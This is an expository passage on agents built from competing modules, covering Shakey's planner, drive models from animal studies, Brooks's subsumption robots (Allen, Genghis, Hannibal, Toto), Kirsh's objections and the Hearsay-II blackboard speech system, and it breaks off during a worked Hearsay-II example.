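# Subsumption architectures, blackboard systems and action selection: agents built from competing modules

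## Behaviors, drives and planners: the background

Behavior-based control builds robots and other artificial agents from many small control programs, each of which links some sensing directly to some action and serves one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles. Roboticists took it up in the mid-1980s as an alternative to machines in which one program works out a plan and the rest carry it out. Related speech-understanding programs from the 1970s used expert modules that cooperated through a shared memory, a design called a blackboard system. Before that, psychologists and biologists had modeled how an animal with several needs settles on one activity. The animal models and the robots share the problem of action selection. Tyrrell's doctoral thesis on simulated animals, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), defined it as choosing at each moment the most appropriate action from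 a repertoire of possible ones.

A delivery robot with a low battery has to reach a room at the far end of an office corridor without running into people. A group stands talking in the corridor. Driving around them uses charge, waiting uses time, and the charger is back the way the robot came. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put nearly the same conflict first among his requirements for a mobile robot in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The robot may have to reach a point while avoiding nearby obstacles, or arrive quickly while conserving power. He added that the relative importance of goals depends on the situation, and that a robot pursuing an urgent goal must still meet basic ones. For a robot that inspects railroad track, getting out of the way of a train matters far more than looking at the next ten ties, but it still has to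 keep its balance as it gets off the rails.

### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985 most researchers in artificial intelligence would have used a planner to resolve the whole conflict. *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history of the period by the robot engineer Gat, describes the standard design, known as sense-plan-act. A sensing system turns raw readings into a model of the world, a planner uses the model and a goal to generate a plan, and an execution system issues the actions in the plan. Information flows only from sensing to planning to execution. In the office case, the planner would use the model to weigh distance, people and charge, and choose the single route that best served all three. The robot's actions would fit together because one program had chosen them all.

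The best-known example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and wire whiskers that sensed touch. A large computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which let a reader follow one task through the machine.

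An experimenter typed an English sentence telling the robot Shakey to block a particular door with a particular box. The world model for this task held 170 logical statements giving the positions of walls, doors, boxes and the robot. A language program converted the sentence into a formula that would be true once the job was done. For each action Shakey could take, the planning program, STRIPS, had a description of the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements the action makes false and the statements it makes true. STRIPS used these descriptions to compose a sequence of actions that would make the formula true. The sequence had five steps: go to the door of the starting room, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place. A separate program, PLANEX, then supervised the execution. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) set out this division between planning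 and execution.

Then the experimenters put an extra box in front of the second door, where the model showed nothing. A camera routine found the path blocked, measured the box and added it to the model. PLANEX looked for another way of filling in the same general plan, found a route through a different room, and sent Shakey in through the very door that it had to block afterwards. (This account is a script that the team wrote beforehand. They later carried out the experiments and filmed them.)

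Shakey could adjust its plans as it carried them out, contrary to the caricature of a robot blindly following a stale plan. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective with two of the original builders among its contributors, stresses that PLANEX could detect a failure, replan from that point, and skip steps if luck had already brought the robot closer to its goal. Beneath the planner, Shakey's intermediate actions were tables of conditions and responses. The program scanned each table from the top, ran the response for the first condition that held, and started over. These actions were close to what roboticists would later call behaviors.

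In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks found Shakey and two other early robots, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, excruciatingly slow even with the most powerful computers of their time and place. Feigenbaum, who admires Shakey, guesses that it never covered a kilometer in its working life. The robots' surroundings also barely changed. In some Shakey runs, somebody would secretly move a block, perhaps once in many hours. Shakey would not perceive the move, though it might later register the changed scene if the change affected its current subtask. The only thing that moved around the Cart was the sun, and the shifting shadows were enough to ruin its estimate of its own position. Brooks noted that nobody extended any of the three robots to a world in constant motion.

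Shakey's rooms also helped it a great deal. SRI's team painted the blocks red, grey and white so that their edges showed up on camera, lit the rooms evenly, and fitted dark baseboards against a pale floor. Brooks argued in *New Approaches to Robotics* that Shakey worked only because of this engineering. He also conceded that twenty years later nobody had shown a robot matching all of Shakey's abilities in a more ordinary setting, which is a problem for both the planning and behavior-based camps.

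Gat attributes the trouble to the design itself. Planning takes time, and the world may change meanwhile and invalidate the plan. If one step has an unexpected outcome, the later steps run in circumstances they weren't meant for. Robot laboratories called the symptom "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to sprint after the machine to hit the emergency stop. PLANEX handled failed steps reasonably well, since it checked the state of the model after each action, but it didn't help with people in a corridor, who would move again before the robot had finished modelling them.

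On Brooks's own account, however, perception and model-building took most of the computing time, and planning took relatively little. His evidence counted against building a full model of the world before acting. It did not settle whether robots should plan, and that question was bound to come up again as computers got faster. He also had an engineering objection that does not depend on speed. In a chain that runs from sensing through modelling and planning to the motors, an engineer must build some version of every link before the robot can move, and a change to one link tends to force changes in its neighbors.

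### What the study of animals supplied

Psychologists and others who studied behavior already had explanations of how animals cope with shifting needs in a changing world. Clark Hull, an American psychologist writing in the 1940s, held that a bodily need such as hunger produces a drive, which energizes behavior until the animal satisfies the need. In his formula, the tendency to make a response equals drive multiplied by the strength of the learned habit. Engineers kept a simpler notion of drive as a variable that rises with a need and pushes the agent toward actions that reduce it. For example, a robot's drive to recharge rises as its battery runs down.

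Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behavior), pictured each instinctive activity as a tank that slowly fills with fluid. The fluid and a suitable external stimulus together push the valve open, so an animal that hasn't performed the activity for a long time needs a weaker stimulus. His Dutch colleague Niko Tinbergen arranged instincts in a hierarchy, with reproduction, for example, above fighting and nest-building. The right stimulus unblocks one branch, and branches at the same level inhibit one another.

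Ethologists also adopted a distinction that the American zoologist Wallace Craig drew in 1918. Appetitive actions lead up to satisfying a need (searching for food, walking toward it), and consummatory actions satisfy it (eating). The distinction makes selectors harder to design because hunger falls only when the agent eats, so another need can become stronger during the approach and divert it. The problem is worse for a robot that needs to recharge, since driving to the charger drains its battery further. But one walk can bring an animal closer to both food and water, while eating and drinking at the same time is much harder.

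### Modules, selectors and planners

The word "behavior" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Gat writes "Behavior" for a piece of code and "behavior" for what an observer sees the robot do when that code runs in some environment. Here a behavior is the piece of code. Several behaviors in one body will eventually issue incompatible commands, and Tyrrell points out that without arbitration the resulting mixture of motor commands would be chaotic. An arbitration rule settles such conflicts. In Brooks's layered robots, for instance, the wiring lets one module override a signal going into or out of another.

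A central planner and a central selector do different jobs. The planner predicts the outcomes of actions and composes a course of action from them. The selector only decides which module acts now. Suppose that the office robot runs these three behaviors, and a small program checks them ten times a second:

- Avoid: if anything is within half a meter, turn away from it.
- Recharge: if the battery is under 20 percent, head for the charger's beacon.
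- Deliver: head for the destination's beacon.

When more than one module tries to control the wheels, avoid takes priority over recharge, and recharge over deliver. The robot makes no predictions, has no map and does not estimate whether its charge will last the trip. But one component applies this priority rule at every tick to decide which module steers. Without the rule, a robot with 15 percent charge that meets a person would receive three different steering commands at once.

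Doing without a planner also has a drawback. If the robot sets out with 25 percent charge and needs 30 percent for the trip, it will turn back about a sixth of the way there, having achieved nothing. With a planner, it would have charged first.

Some real systems combine action selection with prediction. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi, which Brooks describes in *New Approaches to Robotics*, played a video game with a network of logic gates. Some gates detected features of the situation, others suggested actions, and a fixed order of priority selected one. But Pengi could also project the consequences of an action such as launching a projectile, which is a limited form of prediction. Gat's design includes both a selector and a planner. A "sequencer" picks the behavior to run, normally without search or prediction, while a "deliberator" plans so slowly that the robot may switch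 behaviors several times before the result arrives. Selection can also happen without a separate executive module. According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, it emerges in some simulations from competition among parallel channels that run from sensors to motors.

A composite agent is one body whose behavior is the joint product of modules with their own goals, where a module's goal is the state of affairs it works to bring about. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a similar idea, decomposing a system into "independent and parallel activity producers". The toy office robot is a composite agent, but Shakey mostly was not, because it worked toward one formula at a time.

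### What to look for in a running agent

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions fit together as the pursuit of a stable set of goals. An observer can judge it from a record of the agent's movements without knowing how the agent works internally. Brooks claimed that coherent intelligence can emerge from separate components interacting in the world. Simple arithmetic can show that it may also fail to emerge.

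Dithering is switching between goals so often that none is reached. Suppose an animal's food and water are ten minutes' walk apart. Its hunger and thirst each rise by 0.1 a minute, a mouthful of food or water lowers the matching need by one point, and the animal always serves whichever need is greater. It stands at the food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9.5. One bite lowers hunger to 9, so thirst is now greater and the animal leaves for the water. When it arrives, hunger is 10 and thirst is 10.5. One sip lowers thirst to 9.5, so hunger is greater and the animal turns back. Each round trip adds two points to each need and removes only one, so the animal eventually dies even though food and water are both plentiful.

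Persistence, staying with an activity after its need is no longer the most pressing one, solves this problem. If the animal keeps eating until hunger is three points below thirst, it gets several mouthfuls for each walk and both needs come down. Some models of the brain's selector get a similar effect from positive feedback, which helps to maintain an action once the circuit has selected it, as *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* explains. Too much persistence is a fault too, as when the animal goes on eating with a predator in view. It also works against opportunism, which means using an unexpected chance to advance some goal, as when an animal on its way to water stops at a berry bush. PLANEX was opportunistic within a single plan when it skipped unnecessary steps.

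A compromise action is no module's first choice but serves several modules at once. In one of Tyrrell's examples, an animal can go west to food worth 0.8, or east to food and water worth 0.6 each. If we add a pool worth 0.8 to the north, the hunger module ranks west first and the thirst module ranks north first. A rule that sums the modules' preferences picks east, with a total of 1.2, but a selector that hands control to the strongest module cannot. Combining modules' outputs can also be dangerous. If one module steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average goes into the pillar. Modellers of the brain's selector use the term "distortion" when losing options partly influence the winner's action, and they count it as a defect.

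A robust agent keeps behaving sensibly when its sensors, modules or environment fail or change. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks asked that a robot rely on its remaining sensors when some fail, that it still behave somewhat sensibly when its surroundings change drastically, and ideally that it keep working despite faults in its own processors. An agent can be robust without being coherent. For example, an office robot whose deliver module has failed may still avoid people all day, which is robust in a way, but it delivers nothing.

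### Kinds of evidence

Most of the early evidence consists of working robots. A working robot shows that a design can do the job in the setting where it was tested, but not that the design was responsible for the success or that a rival design would have done worse. Brooks acknowledged in *New Approaches to Robotics* that explicit experiments were rare in the field, and that demonstrations came without control experiments and with very little quantitative data.

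Ranking designs requires testing several mechanisms on the same problems. Tyrrell did this in simulation because the robots of his day perceived and manipulated too poorly to be given a complex selection problem. He acknowledged that a simulation can build in false assumptions about sensing and action, whereas people who work with robots quickly learn that sensors err and intended actions fail. A ranking from a simulation may therefore not hold for a robot in a real corridor.

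Formal arguments can establish what follows for any agent that meets stated conditions, but whether real agents meet them remains open to dispute. Robots with selectors copied from the vertebrate brain test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient to control a body, but they don't show that animals use it. Engineers' reports of failures reveal limits and often contain more information about mechanism than reports of successes, because the engineer had to work out what went wrong. However, these reports come from a handful of projects, and it can be hard to separate a flaw in the architecture from a flaw in one team's code. Commercial products provide evidence from long use in strangers' homes, which laboratories can't, though usually on a task that the manufacturer has kept narrow.

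## Brooks's layered robots: what the working machines showed

A sense-plan-act robot cannot move until every stage has been built. Brooks proposed building a complete robot that could do very little, then adding to it. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* he listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders, at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes. At level 7, the highest, it reasons about how objects behave and adjusts its plans accordingly.

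Each level gets its own layer of control. The engineer builds the bottom layer, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it. The next layer can read signals inside the one below and replace some of them, while the lower layer goes on running as if it were alone. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because the higher layers take over, or subsume, the roles of the lower ones. He expected it to make robots robust as well as easier to build, because if a higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layers' commands still reach the motors and the robot falls back on simpler behavior.

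### Modules and wires

A layer consisted of small modules, each a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a short list of named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks's machines could also store a few values. In each state, a machine either sent a message, stored a value, tested a condition and branched to one of two other states, or waited for a message to arrive or a delay to run out. None of the modules he had written needed more than sixteen states.

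Wires carry messages from one module's output to other modules' inputs. Each input line holds only the latest message, so if two arrive before the module reads the line, the older one is lost. The sender gets no acknowledgement, and each module runs at its own pace. Brooks remarked that messages are lost quite often. This does little harm as long as each message describes current conditions, because a new one soon follows. The modules have no shared memory, which is the main difference from a blackboard system.

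Layers interfere with one another only at modules' inputs and outputs. To inhibit a module, an engineer runs an extra wire to one of its outputs, and any message on that wire blocks the output for a set time. To suppress a module's input, the engineer runs the extra wire to that input. A message on it blocks the usual input for a set time and also goes through in its place, so the receiving module treats it like any other. The arbitration rule is therefore a fixed priority spread across the wiring, and no component compares the modules' outputs.

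In the 1986 design, a single message could hold control for a long period that the engineer had set in the wiring. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, adopted a better scheme from Jonathan Connell's work on a robot arm. Each message held control for only two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so a higher module had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped for any reason, the lower module regained control of the wire in less than a tenth of a second.

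### Levels 0, 1 and 2

The first robot to run this design, which Brooks later called Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, with two cameras and a ring of twelve sonars (sensors that measure distance by timing an echo). A computer elsewhere did most of the processing and communicated with the robot by radio.

At level 0 a Sonar module turned the readings into a rough map of the obstacles around the robot. Feelforce treated each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away and added the forces. When the total was large enough, Runaway sent a heading to Turn, which rotated the robot and passed the command on to Forward, which drove it. Collide monitored the same map and sent a halt message if anything was dead ahead. It had no input showing whether the robot was moving, so it also sent halt messages when the robot was stationary, which had no effect. With this layer alone, Allen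 found a large empty space and sat there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives.

Level 1 added two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produced a new random heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid combined that heading with Feelforce's total, and the result was usually roughly Wander's heading, bent around any obstacles. Avoid's output suppressed Runaway's commands at the input to Turn. The robot still avoided obstacles, because Avoid took into account the same forces that drove Runaway, and Collide could still halt the robot. Avoid did rely on a signal from inside level 0, and later engineers complained about this kind of dependence.

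Level 2 moved the robot toward a chosen goal. A Status module reported whether the robot was busy. When it had been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibited Wander to hold the robot still and reset the modules that tracked the previous trip. Look then searched visually for a corridor of free space and sent the angle and distance of any acceptable one to Pathplan. Pathplan sent headings to Avoid in place of Wander's random ones. Since Avoid might bend these headings, a module called Integrate told Pathplan where the robot had actually gone by adding up the movements measured at the wheels. Pathplan corrected its headings until the estimated position was close to the goal, then stopped sending them, and the robot went back to wandering.

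Much of the coherence of Allen's trips came from one module, Pathplan. It stored a single goal point and kept correcting the robot's course toward it when the lower layers pushed the robot away. Despite its name, Pathplan did not compare routes or predict outcomes.

### A goal behind a wall

The most instructive episode in the 1986 paper is a failure. Suppose that faulty sonar readings place the goal on the far side of a wall. Pathplan sends Avoid a heading toward the goal, and the robot drives up to the wall, where the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall almost cancel out. Avoid discards any movement that would take less than a second, so it sends no command and the robot stops. No module has detected that the goal is out of reach, but Status now reports that the robot is idle. After a few seconds Whenlook responds as it does whenever the robot is idle, by resetting Pathplan,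 which drops the goal, and starting a scan for another corridor.

Allen could therefore recover without a planner. It only had to detect that it was idle and respond in one fixed way. Unlike Shakey's PLANEX, Whenlook had no information about what had failed, and the same response would have worked if somebody had blocked off the goal or if the path had narrowed until the robot got stuck.

The method would fail if Allen slid back and forth along the wall, because the robot would never be idle and Whenlook would never act. The published wiring also has nothing that records which goals have failed, so if the sonars made the same error on the next scan, Allen would drive back to the same wall.

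### What ran in 1985 and 1986

The first version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, an MIT memo of September 1985, reports only a simulation, although the robot already existed. Brooks built substantial error into the simulator because he thought a less realistic one would lead to incorrect control algorithms. Simulated sonar beams bounced off several walls before returning, and every turn and forward movement could be off by up to five percent. With levels 0 and 1, the simulated robot wandered without hitting anything. In the level 2 runs, a stand-in for the vision module supplied exact descriptions of two corridors. The robot detoured around a square obstacle, ended up close to both goals, and went back to wandering.

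The journal version of March 1986 added an account of the physical robot, which had spent "a few hours" wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It had not hit any obstacle, fixed or moving, though Brooks noted that the moving ones had been careful to move slowly. The vision module for level 2 was still unfinished, so a sonar corridor finder replaced it and usually picked the most distant point in the room. When people walked in front of the robot, it detoured and still reached its goal, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles.

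These runs showed that three layers could operate together on a physical robot, and that the lower layers kept working while the higher ones ran. Brooks did not report how many goals Allen attempted or reached, and he had not yet built levels 3 to 7.

### Genghis

Allen's layers controlled only turning and forward movement. Walking is a harder test of whether many modules can produce coherent behavior. Genghis, which Brooks described in 1989, was a six-legged robot 35 centimeters long that weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. Brooks built the controller in eight stages, adding to the existing network without changing it.

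Genghis can stand with two machines per leg, which hold the motors at set positions. To make it walk, Brooks added reflexes. One puts any raised leg back on the ground, and another swings a leg forward whenever it is in the air. A single machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, and if the total is too far forward, it sends every leg a command to move back a little. When one leg swings forward, the five on the ground push backward and the body advances. The raised leg isn't affected, because its own reflex suppresses the backward command. The last machine triggers the legs in sequence, either three at a time every 1.2 seconds or one at a time every 0.4 seconds.

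Walking in this way took 32 machines. Thirty were six copies of a five-machine network, one for each leg, and the other two coordinated the whole body. Genghis now walked, but blindly, and it pitched and rolled badly over obstacles. Brooks added a machine to each leg that eased the leg off when its load was too high. He then added machines that raised the legs higher after they met resistance, whiskers that detected obstacles in advance, and a correction for strong forward or backward tilt. He tested two of these additions by having the robot walk over a single obstacle five centimeters high while two tilt sensors took readings for 12 seconds.

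| Controller | Pitch (standard deviation of readings) | Roll (standard deviation of readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walk | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With force balancing | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With pitch stabilization as well | 1.921 | 0.458 |

The pitch variation fell by almost half. The roll figures mean much less, since the sensors could register only sixteen values across about 35 degrees, and all three figures are smaller than the gap between adjacent values. Still, this is one of the few comparisons in the early work of a robot with and without a particular layer.

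In the last two stages, Genghis walked only when its infrared sensors had recently detected a warm moving body. Another machine turned the robot toward the movement by shortening the backward stroke of the legs on one side. With the final network of 57 machines, Genghis followed a slowly walking person, even though most of the machines only moved its legs and carried no information about following anybody.

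Brooks concluded that coherent large-scale activity can arise from many independent small activities. His abstract calls the networks completely decentralized, which goes too far, because one machine in Genghis balanced all six legs and another set their rhythm. The count of machines supports the wording in his conclusion, "very limited central coordination". The robot's activities also never really competed. It stood still when its infrared sensors detected nobody, so it had no other goal that could interrupt following people.

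### Hannibal with parts disconnected

One of Brooks's 1986 requirements was that a robot cope with failed sensors, but he reported no test of this on Allen. Cynthia Ferrell, one of his students, tested it on Hannibal, a later six-legged robot. According to her *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, Hannibal had over 100 sensors, 19 degrees of freedom (independently driven movements) and eight onboard computers, and its subsumption-based controller ran about 1,500 simple processes at the same time. She developed all the code on the robot, without a simulator.

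A broken sensor is hard to detect because the robot doesn't know what the correct reading would have been. Ferrell, in *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot*, used two checks. In the first, each sensor had a process that checked whether the sensor's readings followed a sequence that a normally stepping leg could produce. In the second, the sensors on a leg voted on what the leg was doing, and a process compared each sensor's vote with the majority. Every disagreement raised a number that Ferrell called the sensor's pain level, and every agreement lowered it. When the number passed a threshold, the rest of the controller ignored the sensor. A single bad reading wasn't enough to exclude a sensor, and a repaired sensor came back into use as its pain level fell.

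Hannibal has to establish whether a foot is on the ground before it takes the next step. It can use the force on the leg, the compression of the ankle, and the position and speed of the shoulder joint. Ferrell ran 200 trials with each of four combinations of these sensors, and Hannibal detected the ground correctly every time. With every sensor working, it had to wait an extra interval between steps 3 times in 200 trials, compared with 120 times when only the shoulder sensor was left, because the leg then had to stop moving down completely before the controller could confirm contact.

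A dead shoulder motor is more serious, since the leg can no longer hold up the body. The controller detects the failure when all the sensors that depend on the motor appear to fail at once. It then disables the leg and switches to a gait that is stable on the other five. The disabled leg keeps signaling that it is on the ground, because the remaining legs would otherwise wait for it. The controller periodically tries the leg again.

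Ferrell tested all this while Hannibal walked over flat ground with holes and cliffs. She disconnected sensors' power, ground or output wires, shifted their reference voltages to imitate drift, and disconnected a motor, introducing these faults singly, together and in various orders. Once, the shaft of the shoulder motor sheared off by itself. The robot recovered within one or two step cycles. She introduced faults only in the left front leg, though the same processes ran on every leg.

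The evidence of robustness is more detailed for this robot than for any other early subsumption robot, but layering alone did not make it robust. Each sensor needed its own hand-written monitor, which contained a small model of how a normal leg behaves. Ferrell had worked out these models by watching the readings as the robot walked. The distributed design helped because hundreds of monitors could run while the robot walked. She also considered a method from David Payton and colleagues, in which a robot has several strategies for a task and tries another when one performs poorly. She objected that a robot with a dead leg would have to try one unstable gait after another before finding a good one.

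### Brooks's case against central representation

Squirt, a robot that Brooks (1990) describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, weighed about 50 grams. It hid in dark corners, waited until a noise had died away, and then moved to a new hiding place near the source of the noise. One layer made the robot move in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness. Another detected which of two microphones had picked up the noise first, waited for some minutes of silence, and drove the robot in a straight line in the direction of the noise. As a result, Squirt drifted toward the center of activity, although nothing in its 1,300 bytes of code represented one.

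In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks generalized from such cases. He argued that a robot of this kind has no central representation of the world and no central control, and that only an observer attributes them to it. The robot consists of competing behaviors whose local interactions look to an observer like the coherent conduct of one agent. He had already suggested in 1986 that complex behavior may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may come from the observer's description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's related idea of the "intentional stance" is that we often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

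Brooks also had reasons for leaving out the central model. He argued that the world is "its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need a copy. He doubted that any one description could serve every purpose. The classic puzzle about a monkey reaching for bananas describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, but this description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. He also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, and very little time after that to produce writing and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place. He recognized that someone could instead conclude from the same history that the invention of symbols sped everything up, but replied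 that robots built around symbols had so far done worse than his.

The claim about observers is right about Squirt. It is less convincing about Allen, because an observer who says the robot is trying to reach the far end of the room is describing the angle and distance in Pathplan. Coherence is also more than the observer's opinion, because describing a robot as pursuing a goal implies predictions that can fail. One of the MIT robots followed moving objects with two unreliable visual routines, each taking over when the other lost the target. It chased a trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug. Brooks noted that the program had no notion of an identifiable object, although to an outside observer the robot appeared to follow one very well. If a second flamingo had crossed the path of the first, the program could not have distinguished them, and an observer who had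 described the robot as following the first flamingo would have been wrong about what it was doing.

### Kirsh's objection, and Toto

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted much of this. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A player doesn't need to think ahead, because a piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. If the player can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap, trying one of them shows which feature to look for. Kirsh calls such behavior situation-determined, but he disputes Brooks's view that it makes up about 97 percent of human activity.

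His argument rests on concepts rather than world models. To have the concept of red, an agent must recognize what red things share, understand that other things could be red too, and combine this with other concepts when considering possibilities. He thinks an agent needs concepts whenever its immediate surroundings don't contain enough information to determine the right action. Somebody preparing tea has to consider the number of guests, whether there are enough cups, and whether the stack on the tray will survive the walk to the parlor. An agent also needs concepts to predict what other people will do, take precautions against a danger that is out of sight, and follow advice, which usually comes from somebody with a different point of view.

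Brooks usually answered that this sort of reasoning takes too long. Kirsh pointed out that speakers choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. Nobody knows how they do it, but their speed shows that conceptual processing can be fast.

Two of his objections concern coherence and robustness. He calls the robots' way of choosing among goals "the refrigerator model of desire". The agent opens the door and takes whatever meets its strongest need at that moment. This works for a few needs in a fixed order of importance. It breaks down when a choice involves taste, diet, comfort and cost all at once, or when the agent should skip a dull breakfast because it can have a voucher for a five-course lunch instead. The early robots never faced this difficulty, because Brooks had wired in their priorities and none of them had two needs that rose and fell over time like hunger and thirst.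 That they didn't dither is therefore weak evidence that the design prevents dithering.

The other objection is that the same failure can call for different remedies on different occasions, so a robot with only a few standard remedies will often apply the wrong one. When Allen was at the wall, looking for another corridor was sensible if the goal didn't exist, but waiting would have been better if the goal was real and a person was briefly standing in the way.

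The robot skills that Kirsh discussed in his paper, last revised in January 1988, were wandering, avoiding obstacles and following corridors. Maja Matarić's robot Toto could also map its surroundings. According to Brooks, it had twelve sonars and a compass, and its lower layers made it wander and follow walls without collisions. Other behaviors recognized landmarks such as walls, corridors and clutter. Above these was a set of identical, unassigned behaviors. When Toto came to a new landmark, one of them was assigned to that place and linked to the behaviors for neighboring places. The map consisted of these linked behaviors, each of which became more active when the evidence suggested that Toto was at its place.

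To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button. Activation then spread through the links from the behavior for the destination, and at each landmark the robot used it to choose which way to go next. The activation kept spreading throughout the trip, so if the robot strayed, the signal was available wherever it ended up. No part of the program held the whole route. Matarić improved the system by adding behaviors, as Brooks's method requires. One addition let the robot predict the next landmark, so that it could recognize that it was lost and later find its place on the map again. Another used the compass to keep a rough estimate of position, which helped the robot tell similar landmarks apart.

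Toto partly answers Kirsh's objection. It used what it remembered to act on places far beyond the range of its sensors, without a central store of data. The network also found routes, although no module was a route planner. But Toto did have representations, in at least one ordinary sense of the word, because each behavior in the map stood for a place whether or not the robot was there. Kirsh had already remarked that even the earlier robots were full of signals that varied with features of the world, and that if such signals count as representations, Brooks accepted representations too. This leaves Brooks with the narrower claim that a robot can do without a central model written in general-purpose symbols.

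The rest of the objection stands. Brooks describes Toto using its map only to get to a place. Nothing in his account would have let Toto accept advice that a corridor was closed that day, or consider the length of a trip together with its battery level to decide whether to go. Because a person chose the destination, Toto never had to choose between goals of its own.

### What a demonstration leaves open

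These experiments don't settle the argument, because neither Brooks nor Ferrell tested a planner or a central selector in the same body on the same obstacles. Brooks compared Genghis with simpler versions of itself, and Ferrell compared Hannibal with and without certain sensors. Good sensors and careful tuning might have made another design work just as well.

The trials were also few, apart from Ferrell's 800 checks for ground contact, and in every case the people who had built the robot chose the course and judged the result. Sometimes they were part of the test, as when the people around Allen took care to move slowly. Audiences at Brooks's talks used to tell him that some small change to the robot's surroundings would make it do the wrong thing. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he called the demand to handle such cases "puzzlitis", because the puzzles rarely occur in practice and solving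 them makes a system more complicated and hence less robust. This is reasonable if the puzzle is obscure. However, a claim that a robot is robust covers changes its builder did not foresee, and only someone else can supply those.

*Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in real software environments such as operating systems and databases, where systematic experiments take far less money, effort and expertise. But such agents never have to deal with a bad sonar reading or a slipping wheel, which Brooks regarded as the central problem.

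Brooks acknowledged in 1990 that there is no advance guarantee that useful behavior will emerge from the interaction of simpler modules, and he compared the designer to a programmer relying on a rule of thumb. He also listed problems his approach had yet to solve, including how to get more than about a dozen behavior-producing modules to cooperate.

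## Blackboard systems: modules that cooperate through shared memory

Hearsay-II, a speech program that a group at Carnegie-Mellon University completed in 1976, combined thirteen modules that were far less alike than a walking robot's reflexes. One measured sound, another looked up pronunciations, and several applied a grammar. Each module read hypotheses from a shared memory, the blackboard, and wrote new ones there. Because no module called another or sent it a message, a programmer could add or remove one without rewriting the others.

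The designers wanted this freedom because in 1973 they could not foresee which kinds of knowledge would help, or how these would interact. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes two sources of error for a speech program. Speakers vary their pronunciation, pause and repeat themselves, and the program's own rules for interpreting sound are incomplete. A listener who can't tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four versions of one short phrase. A whole sentence has far more versions than a computer can examine, so the program has to keep several possibilities open while working on only a few.

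### Levels, hypotheses and the scheduler

The blackboard had a level for each stage between sound and meaning: measurements of the signal, short segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. A hypothesis is a guess about what occupies one stretch of the recording at one level. It has a label (the word "flying", say), a start time, an end time and a credibility rating, here from 0 to 100. Links connect it to the lower-level hypotheses that support it. Two hypotheses compete if they interpret the same stretch in incompatible ways, and the blackboard can hold both.

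A module of this kind is called a knowledge source and consists of a condition and an action. The module MOW's condition was that a new syllable hypothesis existed. Its action looked up the words containing that syllable and wrote the best matches on the word level. MOW never called the grammar modules, but the words it wrote satisfied their conditions. Another module, RPOL, recalculated ratings whenever a hypothesis appeared or changed.

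When a module's condition holds, its action joins a queue. On each cycle, a scheduler gives every queued action a priority and runs the one with the highest. Each action comes with a short description of the hypotheses that triggered it and the kind of change it will probably make. To set priorities, the scheduler combines this description with the length and credibility of the best hypotheses in each part of the sentence, and with the amount of processing since those hypotheses appeared. The scheduler has no rules about particular modules.

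### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

The program answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. One query lasted 2.25 seconds. The first modules cut the recording into segments, grouped these into syllables, looked up words and put 90 word hypotheses on the blackboard. Only "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" were right, and the query's other two words, "any" and "Feigenbaum", were missing.

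The next module looked for neighboring words that the grammar allowed in sequence and whose times fitted together. It produced four starting points, which the designers called islands: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The program then tried to extend them. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and the program eliminated 277 of them by comparing them with the sound. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's designers, scored 85, and "any" scored 65. The program added two phrases to the blackboard, the incorrect "are Reddy" with a rating of 91 and the correct "are any" with 86.

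The scheduler did not pursue either of them immediately, because other islands looked almost as good. It found no way to extend "eight" and dropped it. In front of "and Feldman" the best match was "Feigenbaum", with a rating of 80. "Reddy" had a higher rating, but "Feigenbaum" covered three times as much of the recording, and the scheduler gave weight to length. The program kept working backward, trying "by", "about", "cite" and "not". After it put "any" in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", the module that joins words found that the same "any" ended the phrase "are any". It merged the two into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

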